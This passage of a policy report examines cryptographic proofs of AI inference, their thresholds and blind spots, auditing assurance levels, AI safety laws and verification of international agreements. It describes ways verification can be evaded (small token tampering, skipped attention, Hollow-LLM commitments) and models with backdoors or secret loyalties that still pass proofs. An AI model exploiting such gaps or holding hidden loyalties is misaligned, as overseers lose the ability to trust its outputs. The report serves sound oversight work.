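Song's claim that the serving software runs unmodified is true of its main calculations, which stay in floating-point form, but the provider has to change some settings. By default, the widely used PyTorch software adds up some long sums at low precision. On Qwen3-0.6B, the resulting errors exceeded the rounding limits by a factor of up to 31, so an honest provider using the default settings would have failed the check. Summing more precisely reduced tokens per second by 1 to 3%.

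Recording the computation slowed a model with 4 billion weights by 1 to 13%, with the largest slowdown for long texts and several simultaneous users. The provider must also adopt Song's rule for picking tokens, which slowed the same model by another 4 to 7%. These slowdowns are modest for a company that wants to offer proofs, but they add up across a large service.

#### Samples and thresholds

By default, the proof covers 315 samples, with 105 each from the processing of the input, the computation of the answer and the choice of tokens. The number follows from the spot-check formula. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is (1/2)^105. A provider that gets an unfavourable sample can start again, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service:

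2^64 × (1/2)^105 = 2^−41

This is less than one in two trillion. The guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong, and Song warns that a provider could get almost half wrong on every answer and still pass. A stricter threshold needs more samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion.

| Share that must be wrong for the guarantee to apply | Samples from each group | Total samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
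|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song's warning describes the limit of the guarantee. In practice, one faulty sample invalidates the proof, so a provider with 49% of the computation wrong would almost certainly fail. With 10% wrong in one group, it would pass about one attempt in 64,000, but Song allows for many more attempts than that.

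The default threshold is reasonable for catching a provider that wants to save money, because switching to another model or quantising the weights affects most of the computation. In Song's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, quantisation put 68% of the computation outside the limits, not counting later steps that depended on the faulty ones.

It is much weaker protection against tampering. An attacker could change the account number in a payment instruction by altering only a few tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the system's protection. Even the 10% threshold would not cover them, since a few tokens are far less than a tenth of most answers.

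Long texts are another weak point. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, and most of those comparisons barely affect the result. Song estimates that, at 32,000 tokens, a provider could skip 33 to 37% of the computation without exceeding the rounding limits. This is an upper bound, because it assumes the provider knows in advance which comparisons matter. Song wants each provider to publish the figure for its own model.

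#### Proving times

A newer version of the system lets the customer supply the random seed after the provider has committed to its record. The provider then has far fewer chances to try again, so 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee, with an error probability of at most about one in a million.

| Model | What the proof covers | Samples | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
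| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | A full answer | 315 | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | A full answer | 153 | 570 s | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | A full answer | 6 | 273 s | 7.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One component | – | 1.5 s | 0.02 s |

The first row comes from a less powerful GPU, so the better times in the second row are only partly due to the new design. The two larger models have not had a full test. Six samples are enough to show that the program runs on a model with 4 billion weights, but they offer little security. Only two of the six check the choice of tokens, so an answer with half its tokens wrong would pass both checks a quarter of the time. The test on the 30-billion-weight model revealed the weights it used and did not connect the computation to the answer.

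Song also reports a check that takes 10.1 milliseconds, but this was for a small test circuit of 64 rows, stored in a file the same size as a full proof. The fast checking program cannot yet handle proofs of full answers, so a customer of the 0.6-billion-weight model would have to wait about 11 seconds.

In the newer version, proving an answer from that model took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore suggests that a provider commit to the record of every answer but prove only a random 1% of them, which would roughly double the total computation. Like other spot checks, this works against widespread cheating but would usually miss a single false answer, so a customer who cares about a particular answer would have to request a proof of it.

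Song tried 13 kinds of cheating on the small model, including quantised weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt, and the checker rejected all of them. Song has a mathematical argument that the first version reveals nothing secret, but not yet a full one for the faster version, so a developer with valuable weights would be wise to wait for that before using the faster version.

### A valid proof from a dishonest model

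If these problems were solved and a provider could prove every step of every answer with no extra computation, the customer would know that the committed model, with the committed prompt, gives this answer to this request. The proof would not show that the answer is true or that the model is honest.

The commitment hides the system prompt as well as the weights. If xAI had used such a system in May 2025, an employee could not have changed Grok's prompt unnoticed, because the proofs would have failed until xAI published a new commitment. But if xAI itself had committed to a prompt containing the employee's instructions, every proof would have been valid.

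The committed weights may also be worse than they appear. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model that does little real computation. The proofs are still correct because the answers do come from those weights. To rule this out, a customer needs evidence that the committed weights are those of the model that the developer advertised and someone has tested.

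Even a commitment to the right model does not rule out hidden behaviour in that model. Song places backdoors outside the scope of verifiable inference, and the same applies to secret loyalties. If a model gives slanted advice because it is loyal to a particular company, the proof will still be valid, since it shows only that the advice came from that model.

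## Auditors, laws and agreements that would use the evidence

Most customers who receive a hash, an attestation or a proof cannot judge for themselves whether it is good enough evidence. Older industries use certificates for this. An auditor with access to a company's books certifies its accounts if they meet a written accounting standard, and a company that fails can lose its investors. A certificate for an AI system would also need a stated standard, an independent examiner with access to the evidence, and a consequence for failure.

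A standard for signed training records would have to specify how many training steps the examiner repeats and how large a deviation is acceptable. The examiner would need access to the checkpoints and the data. There would also have to be a penalty for failing, such as the loss of a government contract, or the developer could ignore the result.

### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US non-profit that aims to make outside auditing of leading AI developers effective and universal, according to *The Launch of AVERI* by its co-founder Miles Brundage. In January 2026, AVERI and researchers from more than 20 other organisations published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). All four rank above self-declaration, which means that a developer examines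 itself and publishes the result.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What may escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of tests through the developer's interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
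| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with all weights and training data, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
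| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | New evasion techniques and unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-4 could confirm that a developer had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

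The higher levels depend on the technical methods for checking training and deployment. At AAL-2, auditors use statistical tests to confirm that the company has deployed the model they examined. AAL-3 adds detailed accounts of computing power, backed by cryptographic evidence such as a proof of training. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and the destruction of sample chips to look for signs of tampering.

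Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. This looks optimistic, because nobody has yet demonstrated replay or a zero-knowledge proof on a frontier training run.

A certificate can also go out of date within days, because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. Auditors do not yet agree on how large a change must be to count as material.

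### What the law requires

Four laws now cover the developers of the most capable models. The figures for the US states come mainly from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | Start date | Compulsory outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public summary of the training data, plus risk assessments for the most capable models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
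| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | No | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and an annual audit | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

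The EU dates come from the Act as adopted in 2024, which gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Authorities depend on the developer's own figures to determine whether a training run crossed such a threshold. The training data summary required by the EU also relies on the developer's word. It describes the main sources in general terms, so a reader cannot check it against the weights. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it does not routinely do this for every model.

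Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to independent evaluations, if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) concludes that California, New York and parts of the EU Act generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

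#### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report.

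As passed by the Senate, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The state sees less than the auditor. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, though the developer must keep a copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

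The law requires the framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders and outsiders, so the auditor will have to examine this. However, an unauthorised modification counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor before anyone was hurt might therefore have no duty to report it.

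None of the four laws requires cryptographic or hardware evidence of how a developer trained a model or which model it has deployed. Illinois comes closest by requiring machine-readable summaries of risk assessments to make claims about models easier to verify, but the requirement only affects the format. An auditor could ask for training logs or attestations under the general right of access. It is unclear whether auditors will do so, since the first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

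#### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could go further than Illinois's. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would license auditors. The center could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Auditors would judge whether a developer follows its framework and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

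A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed it, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

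### Objections to audits

Developers worry that auditors will expose their trade secrets. Illinois lawmakers clarified how audits under their AI bill would protect proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, as Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict conditions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a technical safeguard, which uses secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. They have tried it only with small models that were not in commercial use.

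Redactions are harder to defend, because a developer could use them to hide bad news. An outsider can help by reading the full document. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did this for a developer's safety document and was then able to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

#### Auditors paid by those they audit

Illinois prohibits paying auditors based on an audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that such arrangements can lead to approval without real scrutiny, and suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. They do not recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

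They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US set up after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. If this body could withdraw an auditor's licence, the auditor would still have a conflict of interest but would have more to lose than one client.

Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent because there are few frontier developers. In other fields, a common warning sign is a single client that provides more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, even if they all paid equal fees.

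Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. According to Rewind 93.5, Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, was satisfied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. That is plausible for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but less so for finding a backdoor, which few people know how to do.

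#### False assurance

An audit may give people more confidence than it should. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with undemanding standards could therefore pass easily. An auditor could also check every document and still miss a narrow secret loyalty in the model.

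The usual reply is that an audit report should state what the auditor did and did not examine, and how confident readers should be in the conclusion. This helps an insurer or a ministry that reads the whole report, but is less useful to a member of the public who sees only that a model has passed. The federal draft partly answers the objection by asking auditors to judge the framework itself.

#### Cost to small developers

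Brundage and colleagues accept that a start-up might abandon a product if it could not afford even a basic audit. The state laws address this with a revenue threshold. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, an AAL-1 audit would cost at most 0.12% of that revenue by the paper's estimate, so cost is a weak objection to the Illinois law.

Exempting small developers also exempts their models, even dangerous ones. A model trained for one specialised field could be dangerous in that field without being large or generally capable. Thresholds based on training computation can also miss a powerful model if its developer finds a more efficient way to train it. Illinois counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which makes the threshold harder to avoid, but it does not count the computation a model uses to answer requests.

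### Verifying an agreement between states

An agreement between states is harder to check than a domestic law because the verifier usually cannot search a building without permission, and the prover controls the data centres and their staff. If two states agreed to report every training run above a certain size, each would first declare its large data centres, its chips and its planned runs, and inspectors would then compare the declarations with what they found.

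Under Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, and their owners would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced those weights. States would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. Without this tracking, a state could follow the rules at its declared sites and train a forbidden model elsewhere.

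*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices that monitor the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to overlap so that one can detect violations that another misses.

| Measure | What it can show | What it may miss | What can fill the gap |
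|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The sites and runs that a state admits to | Anything the state leaves out | Chip sales records and whistleblowers |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Changes between visits | Continuous monitoring |
| Chip attestation | Which program a chip ran | Forgery by someone with physical access | Separate monitoring devices and inspections |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between machines fits the declared work | Work at a site without taps | Chip sales records and whistleblowers |
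| Power and other physical sensors | Roughly how much computation a site is doing | The purpose of the computation | Replay of a sample of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and orders to cheat | Secrets known only to a few loyal staff | Technical monitoring |

If three measures each missed half of all violations and failed independently, together they would miss one violation in eight. A state that controlled the chips, the building and the staff might defeat all three at once, so the share missed could be much higher. Brundage and colleagues therefore include several separately chosen audit teams in AAL-4, as well as rewards for people who report unaccounted-for computing power. They think this level could be suitable for verifying cooperation between the US and China.

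Monitoring also has to protect the state that accepts it. A device that can read all the traffic in a data centre could be used for spying, so the host state will want proof that the device does only what the agreement allows. Each side would have to inspect the other's equipment, most of which nobody has yet built for this purpose.

#### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Arms control shows how much difference inspections make. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the accounts, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They originally focused on declared material and did not uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. A protocol agreed in 1997 gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

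The treaty is an imperfect precedent for AI because it does not require inspection of the five recognised nuclear powers' arsenals, and an AI agreement that exempted the US and China would be of little use. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, since each side sent inspectors to the other's missile sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to large and small powers. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which was completed in 2023. They also visit private chemical plants under rules that protect commercial secrets, a useful precedent for inspecting AI companies. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has done so. The inspectors' organisation found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining, so even a strong inspection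 system does not guarantee compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the US rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Members still exchange annual reports, whose accuracy depends on each state's honesty.

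AI shares features with both nuclear and biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a large training run is easier to find than a small laboratory. After training, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them onto a few disks. Inspections are therefore more likely to work for limits on large training runs than for limits on who may possess a model.

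### The Manchester Compact and the US–China talks

In November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, which cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks on whether developers are managing the risks, and the use of AI for good.

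The announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts, what they could see or what would happen to a developer that failed. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These could supply the stated standard that a certificate needs. However, the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

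Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the independent checks depend on other governments for now. In September, the G20 countries backed a US-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that approach. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the US and China.

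Those two countries have started to talk but have announced no means of verification. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that President Trump, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Until the two governments publish a text, inspectors would have no agreed rule to check against.
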